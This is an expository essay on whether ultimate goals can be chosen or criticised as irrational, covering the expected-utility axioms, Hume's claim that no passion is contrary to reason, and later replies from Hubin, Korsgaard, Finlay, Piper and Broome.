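# Can ultimate goals be chosen, or be irrational? The view that agents choose strategies, not ends

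## What a utility function is, and what is claimed about it

"The utility function is not up for grabs" is a saying among people who use decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. An agent is anything that acts on preferences, such as a person, a company, or in some cases a machine. Its utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. Decision theorists take this function as given and work out which action serves it best. So do game theorists, who study situations where the result depends on what several agents do. Neither group ordinarily asks whether the agent ought to want something else.

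*The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs*, a wiki page on the online rationality forum LessWrong, argues that decision theory helps people win but does not define winning. On this view, rationality puts no limits on what a person wants, except that people can be wrong about what they actually want and their wants can be inconsistent.

The saying combines two claims. The claim about choice is that an agent chooses its strategy but never its utility function. The claim about criticism is that coherent ultimate preferences cannot be irrational. Ultimate preferences concern things the agent wants for their own sake. Preferences are coherent when they fit together. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, for instance, has incoherent preferences.

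People can easily confuse the question of whether a utility function can be criticized with the question of whether it can be chosen. In a 2012 exchange on LessWrong's *Talk:The utility function is not up for grabs* (2009), a user called DanielLC objected that the saying has things backwards. He argued that a person's prior probabilities (the ones held before seeing the evidence) settle what that person should believe afterwards, but everyone can have their own utility function. Vladimir Nesov replied that a utility function is like a prior, because it belongs to the statement of the problem and nobody can change it. Both could be right, since DanielLC's remark, on its most natural reading, is about criticism and Nesov's is about choice.

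Either claim can also be true without the other. People don't decide to believe that it is raining; they look out of the window and come to believe it. Yet beliefs are the standard example of something that can be irrational. An ultimate end might likewise be unchosen and still open to criticism. Or an end might be chosen but not open to criticism. Someone with no interest in football could pick a team, work at loving it and succeed, and it is hard to see what mistake they would have avoided by picking the other team. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) similarly warns against confusing the idea that people deliberate only about means with the idea that nobody can criticise their ends.

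### Preferences, outcomes and strategies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. "Maria prefers X to Y" is therefore a claim about Maria's evaluation, which is different from the claim that X is better than Y. An outcome is a way things may turn out, described fully enough to include everything the agent cares about. A lottery is an option that leads to different outcomes with known probabilities, and most real decisions are lotteries of a sort.

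The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the method with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. The chance of rain is 60 percent. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it has an expected utility of 5, since the walker gets 5 whatever the weather, so the walker should take it.

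A strategy is a plan for what to do in every situation the agent may face. "Take the umbrella if the forecast is bad, otherwise leave it" is a strategy because it covers both forecasts. A payoff, in game theory, is the utility an agent receives once everyone has carried out their strategies. It reflects whatever the agent cares about, though it is often mistaken for money or selfish advantage. For example, a parent who would die to save a child has a utility function that ranks the child's survival above the parent's own.

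An agent's ultimate ends are outcomes. Actions matter only for what they bring about, and an instrumental end is something the agent wants only because it helps bring about something else. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* strictly separates outcomes from actions, treating them as different types of data in a computer program. One list holds outcomes (a sister lives, a sister dies) and another holds actions (give her penicillin, don't). The utility function assigns numbers only to outcomes, so penicillin is worth giving only because it improves the sister's chances of living. If it stopped working, the reason to give it would disappear, but the utility function would stay the same.

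### The four axioms and the theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive the numbers in a utility function from an agent's preferences between lotteries, provided those preferences satisfy four conditions. Here, A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ~ B means that the agent is indifferent between A and B, and pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

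| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two options. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | Preferences carry over along a chain. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p from 0 to 1, pA + (1 − p)C ~ B |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into both sides, in the same proportion, does not change which side the agent prefers. | A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p above 0 and up to 1 |

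The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u.

The construction assigns utility 1 to the agent's best outcome and 0 to its worst. For any outcome in between, Continuity guarantees a lottery between best and worst that the agent likes exactly as much. The chance of the best outcome in that lottery is defined as the utility of the outcome in between. Independence implies that replacing each prize in a more complicated lottery with its matching best-or-worst lottery doesn't change how good the whole lottery is to the agent. The result is one lottery between best and worst, in which the chance of the best outcome equals the expected utility of the original lottery. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, it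 ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

The usual defence of Transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She walks into a shop with A and pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she came in with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

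Independence is more disputed. In a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. Then the 66 tickets change to pay nothing under either option, which leaves a choice between 34 chances in 100 of $2,400 and 33 chances in 100 of $2,500. Many of the same people now choose the chance of $2,500. Independence forbids this switch, because the only thing that changed was common to both options. Yet the people who switch do not seem foolish, and some decision theorists have built rival theories to accommodate them. Completeness is also doubtful, because a person may have no view on whether losing the pyramids would be worse than losing the giant panda.

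These disputes are about which patterns of preference are coherent, not whether money, pyramids or pandas are worth wanting.

### What the numbers mean, and what they leave out

An agent's preferences only partly determine its utility function. If u represents them, so does any u′ = au + b with a > 0, and no other function does. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, but if one temperature gap is larger than another in Celsius, it is also larger in Fahrenheit. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses the view that the choice of unit and zero is the only arbitrary aspect of a utility scale.

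A utility function has to do more than put the outcomes in the right order. Changing the utilities in the umbrella example from 0, 5 and 10 to 2, 4 and 8 keeps the order the same, but it makes leaving the umbrella behind the better choice. Leaving it now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it. The new numbers describe somebody who minds getting wet less, relative to the other things at stake.

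Each agent's scale has its own unit and zero, so the numbers can't be compared between people either. Two people who both assign 0.6 to an outcome may differ enormously in how much it matters to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), two people could even share every preference, including those over lotteries, while one finds all the options mildly disappointing and the other finds that they range from bliss to torture.

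The most important point for the saying is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives a utility function from preferences the agent already has. The function summarises those preferences but does not explain them. Many earlier economists used "utility" to mean pleasure, and thought that people prefer X to Y because X gives them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and after that preference gradually became the basic notion. Some philosophers go further and point out that a theorist who can represent an agent as maximising expected utility can also represent the same agent as having different beliefs and following a different rule of choice. On that view, it is a mistake even to assume that the utility function is something inside the agent.

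So asking whether Maria can choose her utility function amounts to asking whether she can choose what she prefers, and the theorem doesn't answer that. The same mathematics applies to any preferences that satisfy the axioms, whether they came from her genes, her upbringing, a head injury or ten years of deliberate self-improvement. The theorem does not support the claim about criticism either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside questions about which desires are appropriate. Setting those questions aside is sensible in mathematics, but it leaves them unanswered.

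### Ann and Ben

A town owns a piece of land that could become a nature reserve (A), half reserve and half sports ground (B), or all sports ground (C). Ann wants wild places to exist, for their own sake. Ben feels the same way about sport. Ann's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 0.6 and 1.

| Option | Expected utility for Ann | Expected utility for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| B for certain | 0.6 | 0.6 |
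| Even lottery between A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 70 percent chance of A, otherwise C | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Both turn down a coin toss between the two extremes and take the compromise. If the gamble is instead a 70 percent chance of a reserve and a 30 percent chance of a sports ground, Ann takes it and Ben still prefers the compromise. Ben would give up the compromise only for a gamble with a better than 60 percent chance of the sports ground.

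Ann and Ben have different preferences, not the same preferences on two scales. No positive a and no b will turn Ann's numbers into Ben's, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant never reverses an order. Both of them satisfy every axiom, as does anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility. So Ann can't use the axioms alone to show that Ben is irrational for caring so much about a sports ground.

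Suppose Ann and Ben each have one vote on the town council. Ann can use decision theory to work out how to vote, given what she expects Ben to do, and Ben can do the same. Either can also use it to find mistakes in their calculations. But it doesn't provide a common scale on which her end ranks above his.

### Why a first choice has nothing to go by

The simplest argument for the claim about choice starts with an agent that has no utility function and sets out to pick one. Suppose it is considering Ann's and Ben's utility functions. To choose Ann's for a reason, it has to rank having Ann's above having Ben's, and it needs a standard to do that.

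The candidate utility functions cannot supply the standard for choosing between them. If whoever the agent becomes will get its way about the land, then Ann's function gives 1 to becoming like Ann and 0 to becoming like Ben, and Ben's function gives the reverse. Each function scores its own adoption higher, so an agent that has neither function has nothing to break the tie with.

The agent might use a third utility function, v, to choose. But then the function it chooses is not its first. It picks Ann's ends because having them serves v, much as it might pick a route or a tool, and it does not choose v in doing so. If it chose v earlier, the same question arises about whatever it used to choose v. Any finite history of such choices therefore starts from a standard the agent never chose.

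Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, reaches the same point from the engineering problem of building artificial agents that learn their values as they go. Such an agent must start with some motivation, because without any it would not be motivated to do anything, including learn.

This seems right about the first utility function, but the argument does not justify the word "never" in the claim about choice. An agent with some ends may find that wanting something new for its own sake would serve what it already wants. The regress shows only that such a choice must depend on earlier ends.

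Someone could also reject the premise that the standard must be one of the agent's own preferences. A philosopher who thinks some things are worth wanting, whatever anyone happens to want, will say that facts about what is worth wanting are the standard. The obvious reply is that these facts will not motivate an agent that does not care about them, which is the blank slate problem again. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether recognising that something is worth wanting can motivate a person who has no prior desire to want worthwhile things, and the regress argument alone does not settle the question.

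### "Arbitrary" and "irrational"

People who accept the regress argument often conclude that ultimate ends are arbitrary. Apart from the harmless sense in which the zero of a scale is arbitrary, the word can mean at least four things: that the agent did not choose the end, that nobody could derive it from reason alone, that it has no cause, or that it is unimportant.

The last two meanings are plainly false of most ends. Ann's love of wild places has causes, which might include a childhood next to a marsh and whatever in human evolution made people like greenery. It is also important, since it may be the last thing she would give up and the reason much else in her life matters to her. The dispute is about the first two meanings. Much of the unease people feel when told their ends are arbitrary probably comes from confusing the first two meanings with the last two, and so assuming that an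 end nobody chose or proved must be a whim.

Even the second meaning is weaker than the claim about criticism, because reason might rule out some ends without picking out one correct set. A person choosing a career, for example, has many reasonable options and a few crazy ones. Ultimate ends could be similar, in which case Ann's and Ben's would both be reasonable, but someone else's might not be.

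"Irrational" has a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality separates two questions: whether an agent's attitudes and actions cohere, and whether the agent has reason to hold those attitudes or do those things. Suppose someone wants a gin and tonic and pours from a bottle that she believes contains gin but that actually contains petrol. Her desire, belief and action cohere, but on one common way of counting reasons, she has no reason to drink what is in the glass.

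In that case the problem is her false belief, and her end is fine. The same entry gives a more relevant case. A madman wants, more than anything, to start a nuclear war, knows that pressing a certain button will do it, and intends to press it. He is coherent, and if reasons come from desires, he even ought to press it. But if reasons come from what is valuable independently of his desires, he ought not to, and being coherent doesn't justify pressing it.

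If "irrational" means incoherent, the claim about criticism is true almost by definition, because the preferences in question are coherent. Some philosophers doubt that coherence rules out much, since the options can be redescribed so freely. The claim is interesting only if "irrational" means failing to respond to reasons. It then depends on whether there are reasons for or against ultimate ends. On the Humean view, named after David Hume, who argued that no desire by itself can be contrary to reason, reason can judge beliefs, means and coherence, but not an ultimate end on its own. On the value-based view, facts about what is worth wanting give people reasons for or against their ultimate ends, regardless of what they want.

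Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, describes an argument that one cannot judge means without taking a side in that disagreement, because claiming that someone has a reason to take the means to an end presupposes that the end is worth pursuing. If that is correct, Ann can be coherent in turning up to vote for the reserve, but she has a reason to turn up only if a reserve is worth wanting.

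## Hume's scratched finger: the argument that no ultimate end is contrary to reason

The Humean view comes from a few paragraphs of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, which David Hume published in 1739 and 1740. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume writes that a person could "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason. He says the same of someone who chooses their own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or who prefers what they admit is the lesser good.

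Hume used these examples to attack the old idea that reason and passion fight for control of a person, and that reason wins in a virtuous person. He was not recommending the preferences in the examples. By "passion" he meant desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger, hope and grief, so the word covers ultimate ends.

### Two arguments

Hume argues that reasoning alone cannot move people to act. All reasoning, he thinks, is about either relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or cause and effect. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. If he cared about neither the debt nor anything that depends on it, the total would not move him. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another does not move someone who is indifferent to both. Reasoning therefore directs an impulse that comes from somewhere else. Since only an impulse can hold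 back another impulse, reason cannot resist a passion any more than it can start one, which is why Hume calls reason "the slave of the passions".

Even if this is right, it doesn't establish that ultimate ends are beyond criticism. A desire could fall short of some standard that has no power to move anyone. Hume's other argument matters more here:

1. A thing can be contrary to reason only by conflicting with the truth.
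2. A thing can conflict with the truth only if it represents the world as being a certain way.
3. A passion does not represent the world as being any way at all.
4. So no passion can be contrary to reason.

According to Hume, passions, like headaches, don't represent anything, so they can't be wrong in the way a map can be wrong about a town. He says his anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall does.

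Hume allows two cases in which people call a passion unreasonable. In one, the passion rests on a belief in something that does not exist. In the other, a person misjudges cause and effect and chooses means that won't achieve the end. *Irrational Desires* (Hubin 1991) gives the example of wanting to wear a garlic necklace because of an irrational belief in vampires. Hume's own example is a fruit that he wants because he expects it to taste excellent. Once somebody convinces him that it won't, he stops wanting it. In both examples the mistake is in the belief, and Hume insists that, strictly speaking, only the judgment is unreasonable. Nothing in the fruit example counts against his desire for a pleasant taste, which was why he wanted the fruit.

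Someone might prefer the world's destruction to a scratched finger because he thought the scratch would condemn him to eternal torture. He would be making an ordinary factual mistake. Hume's claim also covers a person who knows what the world contains and how little a scratch hurts, and still prefers the world's destruction.

Hume thinks people find this hard to accept because some passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. On this account, a reader who feels that reason condemns the preference about the finger is probably noticing one of their own calm passions.

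### Does it matter that desires are not true or false?

The claim that passions represent nothing looks wrong, since people are usually angry at somebody and a desire for a fruit is about a fruit. *Was Hume a Humean?* (Millgram 1995) explains why Hume found it natural. Hume thought of ideas as something like mental pictures, which represent things by resembling them. Apart from what they depict, such pictures could vary only in brightness, or "vivacity", and Hume had already used differences in vivacity to separate memories from beliefs and beliefs from idle imaginings. Desires could not be pictures too, because a desire is not just a more vivid belief.

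Philosophers abandoned this theory long ago. Hume withdrew the point about vivacity in an appendix to the *Treatise*, and Millgram finds nothing in Hume's later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* that replaces these arguments. Millgram concludes that Hume's modern admirers can't simply borrow the arguments.

The premise may be easier to repair than that suggests. A desire for rain is about rain, but dry weather doesn't make the desire false, as it would a belief that it is raining. It only leaves the desire unsatisfied. So a desire can be about something without being true or false, and that is all Hume needs. (Some philosophers would resist even this, because they think that wanting something involves seeing it as good, and a person can be wrong about what is good.)

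The bigger problem is the premise that a thing can be contrary to reason only by conflicting with the truth. Hubin points out that this assumes the only kind of rationality is the rationality of beliefs. Derek Parfit, a defender of the value-based view, objected that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. Hubin thinks Hume could have replied that an irrational action is just an action based on an irrational belief.

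But that reply fails too, as Hubin shows with the example of a gambler. The gambler wants only to win as much as possible, and he knows that the events he is betting on are independent of each other, like spins of a roulette wheel. But he bets as if earlier results affected later ones. He has no irrational belief, and his bet doesn't represent anything, yet he is betting irrationally. Some gamblers who bet this way do believe, deep down, in lucky streaks, but the only reason to think they all do is that Hume's argument requires it.

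So although a desire isn't true or false, a standard of reason could still apply to it. Hume's argument fails, but his conclusion could still be true. The gambler's bet is irrational because it serves his desire to win so badly, and the example gives no reason to think the desire itself is irrational.

### What an irrational ultimate end would have to be

Hubin rejects Hume's argument but accepts most of its conclusion, and he tries to specify what someone who denies that conclusion would have to find. He starts with basic desires. A desire is basic if no other desire currently motivates it, whatever its history. For example, a woman who has come to associate turning on taps with a cool drink might come to want to turn on taps for its own sake, and her desire would then be basic.

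People can criticise a basic desire for its effects. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, imagines Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother for its own sake. She has no hope of getting one, but as long as she wants it, she keeps spending time and effort on it, which hinders her other ends. She therefore has a reason to get rid of the desire if she can. A Humean can call an ultimate end irrational in this sense, but only because it interferes with the agent's other ends.

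An intrinsically irrational desire would be irrational whatever else was true of the person who had it, including their beliefs and other desires. Hubin adds that this irrationality would matter only if the desire were "rationally impotent", his term for a desire that gives the person no reason to act on it. Setting aside desires that are logically impossible to satisfy, he doesn't think anyone has found an example.

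The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is irrational if it would not survive repeated, vivid attention to the relevant facts. Hubin replies that he might want tripe for dinner and lose the desire on vividly picturing where tripe comes from. That would show that he is squeamish, but he could still have a reason to eat tripe tonight. Brandt's test does not establish whether a desire *should* survive the facts, which is what counts.

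Richard Norman, borrowing a case from Elizabeth Anscombe, argued that it is unintelligible for someone to want a saucer of mud if she can't say anything about what makes having it desirable. Hubin agrees that such a person would be hard to understand. But we can understand how an action satisfies a desire without understanding why the person has that desire. If she wants to hold a saucer of mud, it is clear why she picks one up. If "unintelligible" means only that she can give no further reason for the desire, then the desire to avoid pain is unintelligible too.

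This comparison with pain is less convincing. Someone who holds the value-based view will say that the way pain feels is itself a reason to want to avoid it, and that nothing about mud gives a similar reason. Hubin answers that this critic relies on a standard outside the agent's desires. One can easily invent an outside standard that condemns any given set of desires, and about as easily invent one that approves of any consistent set, so the critic has to show that reason requires this particular standard. Hubin also suggests that if there were a true standard of what is worth wanting, people whose desires failed to match it might be mistaken without being irrational, like people misled by their evidence. He admits that this could be a quibble about words.

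Hubin argues that the Humean view, on which no desire is intrinsically irrational, is plausible to begin with, so its critics need to offer a better theory, and that the theories he examined are not better. He does not claim to have proved the Humean view. That seems a fair assessment of what his arguments show, at least for readers who share his starting point.

### Was Hume a Humean?

Philosophers and economists usually call a theory of rational choice "Humean" if it holds that people should take the best means to their ends, whatever the ends are. Millgram argues that Hume himself thought no reasoning about what to do is binding, not even reasoning about means. This follows from Hume's premises, because an intention to take the means is no more true or false than a desire for the end, so if desires are exempt from reason, intentions are too. On Millgram's reading, Hume would see nothing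 irrational in someone who wants a persimmon, knows there is one on top of the refrigerator, has no competing desire, and still doesn't form any intention to fetch it.

Sugden (2006), in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory*, also holds that Hume denied that actions can be rational. On his reading, Humean desires are basic psychological urges without propositional content, so requirements of consistency don't apply to them. The stamp collector with circular preferences would lose money but would not violate any rule of reason. This goes further than the claim about criticism, which applies only to coherent preferences.

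Other readers, including Piper (1988) in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, do find the standard view in the text. On her reading, mathematics helps people work out causes and effects, and this knowledge helps them get what they want. She argues mainly against scholars who think that Hume's remarks about calm passions amount to an account of which ultimate ends are rational. Some passages in the *Treatise* fit the standard view less neatly. For example, Sugden (2020) points out in *Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences* that Hume's theory of justice treats people who take a smaller benefit now over a larger one later as making a short-sighted error about their "true" preferences.

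Millgram's reading fits the passage about the finger best, since Hume says there that even a passion based on a false judgment is not, properly speaking, unreasonable. The choice of reading matters little for ultimate ends, because Millgram, Sugden and Piper all take Hume to hold that no ultimate end is contrary to reason. They disagree about whether reason can at least require people to take the means to their ends, and the next objection to the Humean view depends on that question.

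### Can reason require the means and ignore the end?

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) argues that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if some ends are themselves required. If she is right, the view that reason judges means but never ultimate ends is incoherent.

One of Korsgaard's examples is a woman who resolves to get over her fear of roller coasters by riding one, and then walks away in terror. She seems to have failed to take the means to her end. But if a person's end is whatever she actually pursues, then her end at that moment was to get away, and she managed that. On this account nobody can fail to take the means to their ends, so nobody can break the rule that tells them to, and Korsgaard thinks a rule like that can't guide anyone.

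If her end was still to ride the roller coaster, we need to explain why she ought to have followed that end and not the urge to run. Perhaps she had good reason to want to ride, or perhaps riding was what she "really" wanted and people ought to do what they really want. Korsgaard argues that either explanation gives authority to an end, which a rule about means can't do by itself. Korsgaard's objection resembles the argument Raz describes, that a person has a reason to take the means only if the end is worth pursuing.

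Hubin agrees that ends must be something more than behaviour. He imagines Arnold, who pays a dollar to enter the hot tub at a spa, then a dollar each for the sauna, the pool and the hot tub again. Arnold's behaviour alone does not distinguish him from the stamp collector who pays to trade in a circle. If preferences were nothing but choices, no choice could be irrational. But Humeans can easily avoid that result by treating preferences as states of mind that a person may fail to act on.

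For the rest of the objection, Hubin turns to the philosophy of law. A court order is valid because a statute authorises it, and the statute because of some more basic law. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen said that lawyers have to presuppose the validity of the most basic law. H. L. A. Hart thought it was confused to ask what makes that law valid. In his view, the basic rule defines what "valid" means within a legal system, and it has that role because people accept it, so the rule itself is neither valid nor invalid. Hart compared it to the metre bar in Paris, the ultimate test of whether any other measurement in metres is correct.

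Hubin compares ultimate ends to Hart's basic rule. On his view, for an action to be rationally advisable for someone is just for it to stand in the right relation to her ultimate ends. The ends themselves are neither advisable nor inadvisable, and they don't need any authority of their own to make actions advisable.

Hubin accepts that, in his sense, a committed Nazi has reasons to do what furthers Nazism, and says he would urge the Nazi to act against those reasons. So "rationally advisable" no longer settles what anyone should do, all things considered. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it makes the claim about criticism much less interesting. A defender of the value-based view can accept everything Hubin says about advisability and reply that their disagreement was about what people should do.

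Finlay, in *Against All Reason*, goes further and denies that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. He looks for a version of this requirement that people could violate and that everyone could reasonably be expected to follow. On a simple version, you ought to do whatever is necessary to get what you want. But a husband who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring, and can get one only by stealing it, can reasonably give up on the ring. And someone who longs for world peace, but thinks the only way to get it is to slaughter half the world's population, can reasonably refuse to do that and still long for peace.

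After several revisions, Finlay arrives at the principle that if you intend an end and believe you must do something to achieve it, you ought either to intend to do that thing or to stop intending the end. This is reasonable, but he argues that nobody can violate it. Suppose a smoker resolves never to smoke again, then knowingly lights a cigarette an hour later. He may still wish he could quit, but he no longer intends never to smoke again. The woman at the roller coaster has likewise stopped intending to ride it. So the principle describes what intending is, rather than giving a command of reason.

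On Finlay's account, "You ought to turn left if you want the station" still makes sense as advice on how to reach the station. He thinks every "ought" is relative to some end in this way, and that such advice can be useful whether or not reason endorses the end.

Finlay's argument works best for necessary means, and Hubin's gambler is a harder case for him. The gambler still intends to win as much as he can, and no single bet is necessary for winning something, so he has not obviously given up his end and is just pursuing it badly. Finlay concedes in a note that choosing a worse means for no good reason may be irrational, but says he would extend his argument to deny that people can do this either, which would be hard to believe about gamblers.

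Even if both replies failed, Korsgaard's argument would show only that some ends must be required. A further argument would have to show which ones, and whether they rule out Ben's sports ground or the man who puts his finger before the world.

### Howling at the moon and counting grass

Piper objects more directly to what she calls the utility-maximising model, on which being rational consists in getting what you ultimately want as efficiently as possible. The model sets no standard for what you want, so it can't explain what is wrong with spending your evenings howling at the moon, or with the last years of the businessman Howard Hughes. As she describes them, his ends were to stay drugged and half awake in a dark, dirty, sealed room, watch old films over and over, avoid all human contact, and accumulate vast amounts of land and money. Her other example is John Rawls's man who wants nothing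 more than to count blades of grass. Piper finds each of these ends patently irrational. In a later book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she complains that the model lets us call them pathological at most, and so leaves out a connection between pathology and irrationality that seems real.

She also thinks the model is a poor foundation for ethics. Several philosophers have tried to justify a moral theory by arguing that any rational person would choose it, whatever their ends. But if a set of rules serves everyone's ends, it serves immoral ones too. Excluding people with immoral ends from the start would make the justification moral but no longer independent of what anyone happens to want. A Humean can accept this and conclude that ethics needs some other foundation.

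Humeans reply to the examples that an end can be odd, sad or wicked without being irrational. The man who prefers the world's destruction is wicked, and calling him illogical as well would add little to the criticism. Hughes's life was sad, and anyone who cared about him would have wanted to get him out of that room. Hubin asks, "Desires can be crazy, but can they be irrational?", and answers that they can be crazy without being irrational in themselves.

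Humeans can also account for much of the connection Piper has in mind. In real life, someone who howls at the moon every night probably has false beliefs about the moon, or wants other things that the howling ruins, or can't stop and wishes he could. Humeans can criticise all of these. Since strange ends and bad reasoning so often occur together, it would not be surprising if people inferred bad reasoning from a strange end, even in an imaginary case where we stipulate that there is none.

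Rawls's example is a better test, because in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) the man who counts grass is otherwise intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls considered whether the man might be neurotic, but was willing to accept that counting grass was the man's good. Piper's intuition that the end is irrational has some weight, but she describes this sense of "irrational" as "unexplicated". Without an account of it, a Humean can reasonably call the man very unusual without calling his end irrational.

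## Maurice's holiday: can coherence be required without judging ends?

A Humean who won't call counting grass irrational may still criticise people whose preferences don't fit together. Such a Humean would say that a stamp collector who pays for a series of trades that leaves him with the stamp he started with is making a mistake, whether or not stamps are worth collecting. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, argues that Humeans are not entitled to this criticism, because nobody can tell whether preferences fit together without first judging some of them.

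His example is Maurice, who is planning a holiday. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences run in a circle, which Transitivity forbids.

Suppose Maurice plans to stay at home, and a travel agent charges 1 euro for each change of plan. He will gladly pay this to switch to a plan he prefers. She offers him mountaineering, then Rome instead, then the chance to cancel the trip and stay at home, and he accepts each offer. He now has his original plan and 3 euros less.

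### Counting home twice

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) sets out Maurice's explanation. He thinks staying at home makes him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. He also enjoys looking cultured when he picks Rome over the mountains. So he treats staying at home when he could have gone to Rome (Hr) and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering (Hm) as different options. With R for Rome and M for mountaineering, his order from best to worst is Hr, R, M, Hm. All three of his preferences follow from that order, so they are not circular.

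The travel agent's offers now look different:

| Swap | On the first description | On Maurice's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives up home for mountaineering | Gives up Hm for M |
| 2 | Gives up mountaineering for Rome | Gives up M for R |
| 3 | Gives up Rome for home | Gives up R for Hr |

As Maurice describes his options, he has paid 3 euros to move from the bottom of his ranking to the top. Each step was worth a euro to him, so by his own standards he has lost nothing.

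One might object that Maurice has still turned down mountaineering, whatever the agent offered him afterwards. If that makes staying at home look cowardly to him, the last swap does not give him Hr. But then, if he thinks about it, he will refuse the swap and go to Rome, which he prefers to looking like a coward at home.

The travel agent could also start again by offering Maurice mountaineering a second time. Staying at home would then become Hm, and he would pay to get away from it. She could keep doing this, which would be bad for Maurice, but only because each new offer makes his situation worse, as if a neighbour kept calling him a coward and charged him to stop. He has good reason to avoid the travel agent, but his preferences are still coherent.

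This assumes that Maurice really cares about looking like a coward. If he doesn't, he has wasted 3 euros and ended up with the same evening at home that he started with.

### The polite guest

Redescribing the options is sometimes plainly right, even though it can look like cheating. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest whose host offers him a choice of two pieces of fruit and keeps the other. Given a big apple and an orange, the guest takes the big apple. Given an orange and a small apple, he takes the orange. Given a small apple and a big apple, he politely takes the small one. If the outcomes are just pieces of fruit, his preferences run in a circle. But he obviously also cares about what he leaves for his host, and taking the big apple is rude only when it leaves her with the small one. Nobody would advise him to change his manners or his taste in fruit, because the mistake is in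 describing the outcomes without including what the host gets.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss another of Sen's cases, in which the alternatives matter for a different reason. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea. When the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she decides not to go. She has learned something from the offer about the house where she would be drinking the tea, though she hasn't changed her mind about tea itself.

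It is hard to know how far consequences may be reinterpreted. Baccelli and Mongin quote the psychologist Amos Tversky's warning that, without constraints, "the consequences can always be interpreted so as to satisfy the axioms", in which case the axioms would rule out nothing.

### Broome's dilemma

Broome's target is the moderate Humean, who thinks that any preferences are rationally acceptable as long as they are coherent. An extreme Humean thinks that any preferences at all are acceptable. Mamou's reconstruction of the argument comes to roughly this:

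1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences between home, Rome and mountaineering are not transitive, but his preferences between Hr, R, M and Hm are.
3. Anyone with circular preferences can redescribe the outcomes in the same way. If every redescription is acceptable, transitivity forbids nothing.
4. So if transitivity is to forbid anything, some differences between outcomes must fail to justify a preference.
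5. A person who has a preference because of such a difference is then irrational, however well that preference fits with the others.
6. Moderate Humeans can't accept this, because it judges a preference on its own.
7. So they must either become extreme Humeans or stop being Humeans.

Step 3 is true because transitivity applies only to chains of preferences. If each outcome's description includes what the alternative was, no outcome appears in two different pairwise choices, so there are no chains. The stamp collector could likewise say that stamp A when she might have had B is a different outcome from stamp A when she might have had C. Broome asks where this would all end.

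He suggests two ways to carry out step 4. One is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in that way. In both cases, whether Maurice is rational depends on whether it is rational to care about looking like a coward.

Maurice might care about looking like a coward only because his friends would tease him. Then the teasing is another consequence of staying at home, and no Humean would object to including it. The dilemma arises if he minds looking like a coward for its own sake, because we then have to decide whether that ultimate end is sensible before we can decide whether his preferences are coherent.

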